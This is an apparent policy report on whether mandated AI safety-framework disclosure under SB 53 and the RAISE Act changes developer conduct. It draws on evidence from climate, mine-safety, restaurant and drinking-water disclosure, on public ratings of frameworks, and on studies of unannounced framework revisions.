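Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem with mandated disclosure goes deeper than poor design. They made their case in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and later expanded it into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). The book's verdict is that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

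Their main example is fine print, such as the online terms that people accept without reading. In the action cycle, fine print fails at the third step. Better drafting helps little, because people who see dozens of disclosures a week don't have time to study even the clear ones. If that is right, legislatures make the problem worse when they respond to each failure by requiring more disclosure.

*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replied that the two professors go too far because they ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The mine-safety and drinking-water studies below support that reply.

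The fine-print argument also doesn't apply well to frontier AI. Hardly anyone expects chatbot users to read a fifty-page framework. The likely readers are researchers, journalists, rival companies, large customers and state officials, who read long technical documents for a living. SB 53 and the RAISE Act face a harder question at the fourth step, which is what these readers can do about a weak framework once they find one.

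### What climate-risk reports contain

In a climate-risk report, as in an AI framework, a company describes in its own words how it manages a danger that is severe and hard to estimate. The template came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), whose work the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, sponsored. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) ask organizations to report on four areas:

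- *governance*, meaning how the organization oversees climate risks;
- *strategy*, meaning how climate change affects its business and financial planning, or could do so;
- *risk management*, meaning how it identifies, assesses and manages those risks;
- *metrics and targets*, meaning what it measures and what it aims for.

These headings contain eleven more specific disclosures, according to a factsheet from the CDSB, a group that developed climate reporting standards. SB 53's ten topics are similar and include internal governance, risk assessment, mitigation and thresholds. Neither text limits how much risk a company may run.

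The TCFD wrote its climate disclosure recommendations for investors, who want to know what climate change could cost a company. An AI safety framework deals mainly with the harm a developer's product could do to other people, so shareholders have less reason to care if the framework is weak.

### Cheap talk in voluntary reports

Companies could endorse the TCFD recommendations voluntarily, much as AI developers published frameworks before SB 53. For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained ClimateBERT, a language model adapted to climate text, and used it to analyze the disclosures of companies that supported the TCFD. They concluded that the support was "mostly cheap talk". Companies often rearranged information they already had under the TCFD's headings, and they favored the categories that required them to reveal least.

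In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) analyzed 14,584 annual reports published from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index of large firms in developed countries. They measured cheap talk by comparing the number of imprecise commitments with the number of precise ones. For example, a promise to "play our part in the transition" would be imprecise, while a promise to cut emissions by 30% by a named year would be precise.

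Bingler and colleagues found that only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies about climate change, was associated with less cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure was associated with more. These are correlations, and companies with poor records may have been the most eager to join a voluntary scheme. But the pattern fits the action cycle, because companies wrote more precisely when influential investors questioned them.

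The same measure would suit AI frameworks. Counting precise commitments would distinguish xAI's February 2025 draft, which lists tests the company "may use", from the August version, which sets a numerical limit on lying. It would not show whether that limit was sensible, and a sample of a dozen developers is far smaller than one of 14,584 reports.

### What mandatory reporting did to emissions

In 2013 the United Kingdom began to require listed companies incorporated there to report their greenhouse-gas emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, used difference-in-differences to compare these companies with a control group of European firms. The covered companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the controls. Their gross margins, the share of sales revenue left after production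 costs, did not change significantly.

This study is the best evidence that mandatory climate reporting changes conduct, but its estimate of the cut in emissions fell considerably before publication. *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, an earlier draft by Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, put the cut at about 18%. A 2020 draft gave a range of 14% to 18%, along with a 9% rise in production costs that extra sales almost offset. An estimate that roughly halves between drafts depends heavily on the sample or the method, so the study supports a modest reduction better than the exact figure of 8%. Any other change in 2013 that affected UK-listed companies more than their European peers would also distort the estimate.

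Companies can also reduce the emissions they report while total emissions fall by less, or not at all. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* gives the example of a company that installs energy-efficient equipment from a cheap foreign supplier whose factories emit a lot of carbon. The company's emissions fall while the supplier's rise. An AI developer could similarly move a risky test from a model it must report on to an internal one, whose risk summaries go only to the state.

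The UK mandate made companies publish a number, while the TCFD asked mostly for descriptions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are legally binding like the UK mandate, but the disclosures they require are closer to the TCFD's. Readers can't compare safety frameworks numerically to see which company became safer. On this evidence, making frameworks mandatory should stop developers from staying silent, but there is less reason to expect it to make their disclosures precise.

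### Where the climate rules stand

The European Union went further than the TCFD with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), in force since January 2023. Companies had to report how environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters affected them and how their own activities affected the world, using more than 1,000 data points, according to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*.

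The EU cut the directive back before most companies had filed a report. In April 2025 it postponed the duty by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. A further directive, Omnibus I, came into force on 18 March 2026. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover must now report, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026), and member states have until March 2027 to write the change into national law.

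The Commission also cut the mandatory data points in the reporting standards by more than 60% and the total number by more than 70%, and it expects costs per company to fall by over 30%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slashes sustainability reporting requirements by 70% to ease business burdens*. XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the shorter standards are now law.

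Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group that campaigns on lobbying, blames a narrow process. *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) examined officials' meeting records and found that large companies and firms with links to American interests were over-represented in closed-door consultations. Meeting records can show who had access, but not that access changed the outcome. The Commission says it wanted to reduce paperwork.

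California passed two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their emissions. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on climate-related financial risk every two years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

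On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court let part of SB 253, California's emissions-reporting law, proceed. Companies must report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). The first reports were due the next day (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The court temporarily blocked the duty to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain (Scope 3) and all of a companion law, SB 261, on free-speech grounds. It also sent SB 253 back to the lower court to decide whether the Scope 3 rules can be separated from the others (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

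The risk reports in California's climate package most resemble an AI framework, but they have been blocked. It is too early to measure the effects of the package's emissions reports because companies have only just begun to file them.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

American mine inspectors issue a citation when they find that a mine has broken a safety rule, and the government has long made these records public. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports too. The required disclosures include serious violations and orders to close a mine because of imminent danger, according to Crowell & Moring's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements* (2010).

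In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to report. The reporting requirement made an unusually clean test because the information was already available, so any change had to come from putting it in front of investors.

The disclosures reduced citations per inspection hour by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to a summary of the study in Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Another version of the paper by Christensen and colleagues gives about 11% for both. Productivity also appears to have fallen, possibly because miners spent more time on precautions.

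The researchers also found signs that the rule worked through share prices, which executives could not ignore as easily as a government database. When a company disclosed an imminent-danger order, its value fell by 0.39% on average, according to an earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?* For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million.

Federal inspectors wrote the citations, so a company could not lower the count by describing its safety program more favorably. The main weakness is that listed mining companies differ from the unlisted ones they are compared with, so anything else that led the listed companies to improve safety after 2010 would look like an effect of the disclosures.

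This study is narrowly encouraging for AI laws because it suggests that republishing information can matter if it reaches people with money at stake, so SB 53 could have an effect even if critics are right that it mostly republishes what companies already disclosed. But AI developers publish their own findings, whereas the mine owners republished an inspector's.

### The restaurant grades that may not have worked

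The Los Angeles restaurant grades became the standard example of successful disclosure. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% after grade cards were introduced in 1998, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Fung and colleagues relied on this study when they rated the system highly effective.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data, which did not support the earlier finding that the grades reduced illness. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the southern part of the state in the years before the grades. When it ended, hospital admissions dropped across southern California, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the grades appear responsible.

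Ho and colleagues checked this with *placebo tests*, which apply the same method to places where nothing happened. They found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A short explanation of their work adds that the original study left out the most common food-borne germ next to salmonella. The study also covered a short period, and a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so chance could easily produce a large apparent effect.

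Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They showed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, though the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. Grades could still have worked if restaurants in neighboring counties also became cleaner, perhaps because chains apply one standard everywhere. A fading regional outbreak would produce the same pattern, and it explains the placebo results even if the grades had no effect.

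The reanalysis does not prove that the grades failed. Ho and colleagues found that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. Higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence than they look, since inspectors who know that a C will hurt a business may score more generously. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge*, which drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious weaknesses in how grading worked.

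Claims about AI laws face a harsher version of this problem, because catastrophes are much rarer than salmonella outbreaks.

### Drinking-water reports

Since amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. Larger suppliers had to mail it to every customer. *The impacts of the "right to know"*, by Bennear and Olmstead (2008), used this difference in mailing requirements to study 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. The suppliers that had to mail the reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%.

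Severe health violations by water suppliers fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard. This drop was larger than the drop in total violations, which a supplier could reduce by filing paperwork on time without making the water any cleaner.

The result comes from one state, as Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) point out. Larger suppliers may also have improved faster for other reasons, such as bigger budgets or closer attention from regulators.

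Most households can't switch water companies, so customers had little market power over the suppliers. But managers who must mail every household a list of violations have a good reason to reduce violations first. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites the water study as a case of managers acting before the public did.

### When disclosure changed conduct

The cases suggest that disclosure worked when readers could compare companies on the same measure, someone other than the company recorded the results, and readers had some power over the company. AI frameworks do poorly on the first two conditions and unevenly on the third.

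| Disclosure | What readers can compare | Who records it | Who can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD-style climate reports | Little beyond descriptions | The company | Investors |
| UK emissions reports | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | The company | Investors and customers |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and closure orders | Federal inspectors | Investors |
| Restaurant grades | A, B or C | County inspectors | Diners |
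| Drinking-water reports | Violations and contaminant levels | Suppliers and regulators | Households, mainly by complaining |
| AI frameworks and transparency reports | Some test scores, with differing methods | The developer | Customers, investors, researchers and, for breaches, the state |

Companies' carbon emissions can be compared because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company. AI developers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and each sets its own thresholds. Scores on shared tests come closest to a common measure, but developers change the tests, as xAI did with MASK. Outside raters can score developers' safety frameworks on one scale, but their ratings may disagree, as ratings of companies' ESG performance often do.

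When companies must all report the same measure, they may also be tempted to improve the reported figure without improving what it measures. After the United States required factories to report toxic releases, some companies changed how they estimated pollution or switched to unlisted chemicals. Hospitals that must publish some safety figures may neglect those they don't have to publish.

Mine inspectors are independent of the mining company, whereas AI developers can run and summarize their own safety tests. The UK emissions study suggests that self-reporting can be good enough when the quantity is physical and familiar, but a developer's judgment that a model gives "no meaningful help" to a bioweapon maker is neither a physical quantity nor a familiar one.

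In other fields, some readers of the disclosures had power over the company. Investors could sell mining shares, and regulators could refuse a bank's merger. Large businesses that buy AI services could demand better testing, but they mostly want a capable and cheap model, and the victims of a catastrophe might never have been customers. State officials can't block a model's release on the grounds that the developer's promises were weak.

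Water suppliers improved under disclosure laws even though their customers had almost nowhere else to go. AI companies also care about embarrassment, and their safety staff may use a coming disclosure to win an internal argument. Unlike AI companies, though, water suppliers had a list of violations to be embarrassed about.

In the mine, restaurant and water studies, each disclosure showed how well a business had followed rules that inspectors or regulators already enforced, so it added pressure to comply with an existing standard. These studies can't show that disclosure would have worked without such a standard, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no underlying standard for safety testing.

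Weil and colleagues, who generally favor disclosure, advise governments to look for other tools when no agreed measure exists. They add that standards may be more useful for getting companies to adopt particular safety practices, which supporters hope the AI laws will do. This advice comes from experienced researchers, but no experiment has tested it on AI. Disclosure rules can also improve over time. New York's DIGIT could consider requiring any developer that publishes a score on a shared test to also publish the settings and scoring rules. Readers could then tell whether two scores measured the same thing, though the developer would still decide which tests to run.

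## Public ratings of safety frameworks

Several research groups and nonprofits read AI developers' safety documents and publish scores or letter grades based on them.

### The argument for a race to the top

Supporters of disclosure hope that these ratings will make developers compete over safety. The law requires every large developer to publish a framework, and raters compare the frameworks on a common scale. Engineers choosing an employer, businesses buying AI services and politicians would see the results. A developer near the bottom would then adopt better safety methods to protect its reputation, and the rivals it overtook would have to improve in turn. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has called for such a "race to the top". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence used the same phrase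 when it published an early comparison of company policies.

Public ratings can lead developers to improve their safety methods only if the ratings measure something related to safety and agree with one another well enough that a developer knows what would raise its score. They also have to reach people whose opinion the developer values. And the developer has to find it easier to raise its score by improving its methods than by improving the wording of its framework.

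SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, rated developers in 2024, before SB 53, when publishing a framework was still voluntary. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer withdraw its framework or leave out a topic on which it does badly.

### Scoring frameworks line by line

SaferAI's rating is the most detailed. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scores twelve developers on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the framework sets a *risk tolerance*, the most risk the company will accept, for each kind of danger. A framework that doesn't mention risk tolerance gets 0%. Partial coverage with few details gets 25%, thorough coverage with minor gaps gets 75%, and only exemplary coverage gets 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher made the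 first judgment on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- *identification*, meaning how the company finds risks;
- *analysis*, meaning how it sets tolerances and thresholds;
- *treatment*, meaning its safeguards, security and monitoring;
- *governance*, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. None reached 25% on defining risk tolerances that an outsider could verify. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because most frameworks described research the company hoped to do.

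The scores are low partly because the researchers took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. The Leverhulme Centre had earlier scored companies on 42 policies written for frontier AI, and the best company met 82%. The two groups scored different documents at different times, but the difference in criteria surely explains much of the gap.

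The researchers scored only the text of each framework, so they checked whether it describes a process, not whether the process is good or whether staff follow it. A developer still gets credit for a danger threshold that no model will cross. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati developer G42.

SaferAI's ratings from different years should be compared with care because their scope has changed. In 2024 SaferAI scored everything a company had published, including research papers, but it has since rated only safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI was using 65 criteria by July 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

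### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on much more than their frameworks. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Most of the evidence is public, and the rest comes from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then award letter grades in the domains they know best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

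Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

Five of the nine have published frameworks. The table lists their SaferAI scores beside the Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks alone, including those from the earlier July and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*.

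| Developer | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

In February 2026, shortly before receiving its best grade, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell short. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The higher grade may still be fair, since the reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it with outside reviews of its risk reports. But a reader who saw only the grades would conclude that the framework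 had improved and would not know that the company had given up its strongest promise.

The overall scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, do not suggest a race to the top either. The average for the same five companies fell slightly over the first months of SB 53, from 1.87 in December 2025 to 1.78 in July 2026. This drop is poor evidence against the law, because the institute added a panelist and two indicators about real-world harm between those dates.

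### An index that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of the public ratings. Its researchers give companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman et al., *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

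Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, many of which had not submitted a report. But companies that stayed in the index also lost points. Meta fell by 29, Mistral by 37 and OpenAI by 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

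Many of the indicators, such as water use, data workers' pay and the sources of training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, because it is open about its model, but the score is not evidence that the model is safer than others.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that the researchers scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If that is right, a rating pushes the lowest scorers to improve but then stops having an effect, so it puts little pressure on the largest developers.

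### When the raters disagree

A developer can only climb a ranking if it knows which criteria and weights the raters chose. SaferAI's scores for three frameworks show how much the weights alone can matter. With each of the four groups of criteria weighted at 25%, Microsoft ranks ahead of Amazon, and Amazon ahead of xAI.

Someone could reasonably object to equal weights. If a company fails to notice a danger, its safeguards and committees have nothing to act on, so perhaps identification and analysis should count for 30% each and the other two groups for 20% each. xAI's score is then

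(0.3 × 22) + (0.3 × 21) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.2 × 16) = 17.1

and the order of the three companies reverses.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | 30/30/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 17.1 |

These gaps are small, and some are within the rounding of the published figures. Rounding doesn't explain xAI's rise from last to first, though. With weights of 40% on identification, 40% on analysis and 10% on each of the others, xAI scores 19.3, compared with 15.2 for Amazon and 13.3 for Microsoft. A company that says almost nothing about safeguards can rank first or last depending on how much weight safeguards get.

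Raters of companies' ESG performance have long disagreed with one another. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading ESG raters and found that their scores had an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs of raters ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. By comparison, the ratings of the two best-known credit-rating agencies correlate above 0.9. Differences in how ESG raters measured the same topic accounted for 56% of the divergence, differences in which topics they included accounted for 38%, and differences in how they weighted topics accounted for 6%.

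The AI ratings differ for the same reasons. SaferAI rated Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, an independent project that tracks developers' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch counts research and other activity. SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework relied heavily on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

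Two raters can reach different results even when they assess the same things. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, which also shares its evidence, but has its own panel do the scoring. In December 2025 the panel graded both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks C+. That month, SaferAI's researchers scored them 34% and 20%. Google DeepMind could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions from the two ratings about whether it needed to change anything.

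Disagreement between the ratings matters less for the highest- and lowest-rated developers. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings of frameworks, and xAI is last of the five in SaferAI's scores and in the institute's latest grades. Ratings can probably identify a very thin framework, but they are a much less reliable guide to which changes would raise a mid-ranked developer's rating.

### How developers have responded

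Companies' responses to the transparency index are better documented than their responses to any other rating. In 2024 the index's researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and fourteen did. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and companies set up internal processes to prepare the reports. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The index influenced how companies worked internally, but the change was in disclosure. Several companies gained points by clarifying that they used no human labor to create training data, which did not require them to change how they built their models.

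Meta looks like a better candidate for a change in methods. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, and reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing and a more detailed framework. Meta's change of AI leadership and approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe could also explain these changes. The rise in rank is weak evidence by itself, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai fell at the same time. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have ranked fourth in July even at 1.10.

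Neither example shows a developer changing a safety method because of a poor grade. An internal memo in which staff cited the grade and asked for money for a new test would be much stronger evidence.

Companies can also respond in ways that take less effort. xAI answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but not in 2026, when it fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral may have a point, since it releases models for anyone to download and modify. But it also can't easily withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which seems to be a reason for more testing before release.

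### Who acts on a ranking

Defenders of ratings can reply that a rating needs to influence only a few groups the developer depends on, and that nobody expects the general public to read it.

Public ratings most plausibly influence developers through their employees. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites earlier research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. This effect is hard to observe from outside, and it is weakest at companies whose staff don't care about the ratings.

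Business customers have more money at stake. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the results as a matter of how AI vendors govern themselves and warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. The three highest scorers on the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that corporate buyers ask for documentation. This is only a correlation, and those buyers may care more about the source of the training data than about the risk of bioweapons.

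Insurers could charge low-rated developers more for liability cover, which would give those developers a financial reason to improve their ratings. But an insurer would want evidence that low-rated developers cause larger losses, and too few catastrophes have occurred to check this.

Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index influenced the EU's transparency requirements for general-purpose AI models and a bill in the US Congress. This influence on lawmaking may be the ratings' most valuable effect so far, but it does not support the claim that developers improve because ratings embarrass them.

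Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) conveyed the main finding of the July index well, but the report that NDTV carried swapped two companies' rankings, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### Where copying the best stops

If the pressure works and every developer copies the best of its rivals, each framework would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI's researchers calculated this by combining the highest score that any of the twelve developers had earned on each criterion.

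Comparing frameworks is useful because a developer can't easily claim that a promise is impossible if a rival has already made it. Copying other companies' commitments would help most with governance, where a framework combining the companies' commitments would score 75%, against a median of 20%, because companies can borrow board committees and audits from banking and aviation. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best scores on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but note that ambitious promises are easier to make for a company that is unlikely to have to keep them.

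The combined framework would score only 39% on risk analysis. No developer has worked out how to state a risk tolerance that outsiders can check, so if the others matched the leader, all of their risk tolerances would still be vague. Improving on the leader would take new research, and a ranking gives the top company little reason to fund it.

Comparing developers can also lower standards. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and warned of a race to the bottom. In the companies' defense, the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds would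 put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. A higher grade would do little to offset that disadvantage.

The cheapest way for a developer to raise its ranking is to rewrite its framework to match the rating criteria. Suppose that moving up one place is worth $2 million to a developer in easier hiring and extra sales. A new six-week test would cost $1 million and have a 40% chance of moving it up, so the expected gain is 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000, less than the cost. Rewriting the framework's section on testing would cost $50,000. Even with a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is $200,000, four times the cost. A developer that cared only about its rank would rewrite the section and skip the test. SaferAI makes the rewriting easier by publishing suggested improvements for every criterion, but these suggestions also make its rating useful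 to a company that sincerely wants to improve.

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking a promise it wrote to please raters, which used to carry no penalty. This should make hollow promises rarer. But a cautious lawyer can avoid the risk by changing "will" to "may", and SaferAI deducts points for "may". The wording that scores best with raters also exposes a developer most to the Attorney General, so a developer that fears the penalty more than a low score has a reason to promise less.

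## Scrutiny by researchers, journalists and employees

A developer that changes "will" to "may" in its safety framework lowers its risk of a penalty, and the change harms it only if somebody notices. Raters, who score many companies, may miss it. A researcher or reporter who follows one company closely can compare its promises with its actions or its earlier promises, and publish any discrepancy. The developer must then defend the discrepancy, fix it or ignore the criticism. Disclosure could therefore change safety methods even if no customer ever read a framework.

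### What a reader needs

To find a gap, a reader needs a text that does not shift, dated copies of earlier versions, and facts about what staff do.

SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, but it does not require them to number or date the versions or to keep old ones online. Zhu tried to collect every public version of developers' frameworks, but had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not recover three known versions. Developers had also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the replacements made minor fixes, such as correcting typos. But when Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, it deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

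Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changes it reports.

The law provides less information about what developers do in practice. Transparency reports summarize risk assessments, and the ban on materially false statements gives readers some reason to trust the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

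Developers may also redact what they publish, but the statute's text, reproduced by AGORA, requires each redaction to be "necessary" for a permitted purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. Some redactions are sensible, since a list of the exact topics a bioweapons filter blocks would help someone trying to get around it. But no official approves redactions in advance, and the Act gives readers no procedure for challenging them. The unredacted copy that developers must keep is more useful to the Attorney General in a lawsuit than to a researcher.

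If a framework promises to delay any model that scores above a redacted figure on a hacking test, readers know that a limit exists, but they can't tell from the published page whether the company has raised the figure from 40% to 70%.

Because the law requires only summaries of test results, a developer can usually omit an awkward detail without making a redaction that readers could notice and ask about.

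### Measuring unannounced changes

Zhu's *Silent Revision*, from September 2026, measures how well readers could follow changes in frameworks from the developers' own explanations. It covers 43 framework versions from twelve developers, including replaced files. Seven developers had published at least two labeled versions, and Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which contained 710 commitments.

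A commitment is a statement that the developer will do something, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each one in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it to another document. New commitments counted as additions. A change was *material* if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
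- who carries it out;
- how strongly it binds the company;
- what the company will disclose;
- what happens after a given result.

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was *announced* if someone who read only the account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partly announced* if the account named the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change. If the account did not identify it at all, it was *silent*. The *silent revision rate* has two forms:

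strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Of the 41 commitments in the December 2023 version, it left 9 materially unchanged, weakened or removed 30, and strengthened 2. It also added 10, making 42 material changes in total. OpenAI announced 18 of these changes in its 12-item changelog, partly announced 14 and left out 10.

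strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 0.57

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 0.24

OpenAI's twelve announced items include a new clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI also made changes that it did not announce, including dropping a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The new version has only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation.

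xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so its rate is undefined. In the other eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes were silent under the strict rule, a rate of 64%, and 118 were silent under the lenient rule, a rate of 30%. Changes to how developers conduct their tests, which matter most for the spread of safety methods, had a strict rate of 72%.

Long explanations did not help readers much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 rewrite, which loosened its promise to pause development, and had a strict rate of 67%. Google DeepMind explained its April 2026 revision in 358 words and had the lowest rate, 48%. Microsoft used 291 words and had the highest, 86%. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, but eight pairs are too few to establish the pattern.

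### Weaker promises and quieter announcements

Zhu found that 75% of traced changes to existing commitments were weakenings: 230 of 306 material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up 48% of all 479 material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, and without those mixed cases the 75% falls to 70%. The count does not measure whether the new commitments protect the public better.

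Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs, though four pairs had four or fewer strengthened commitments.

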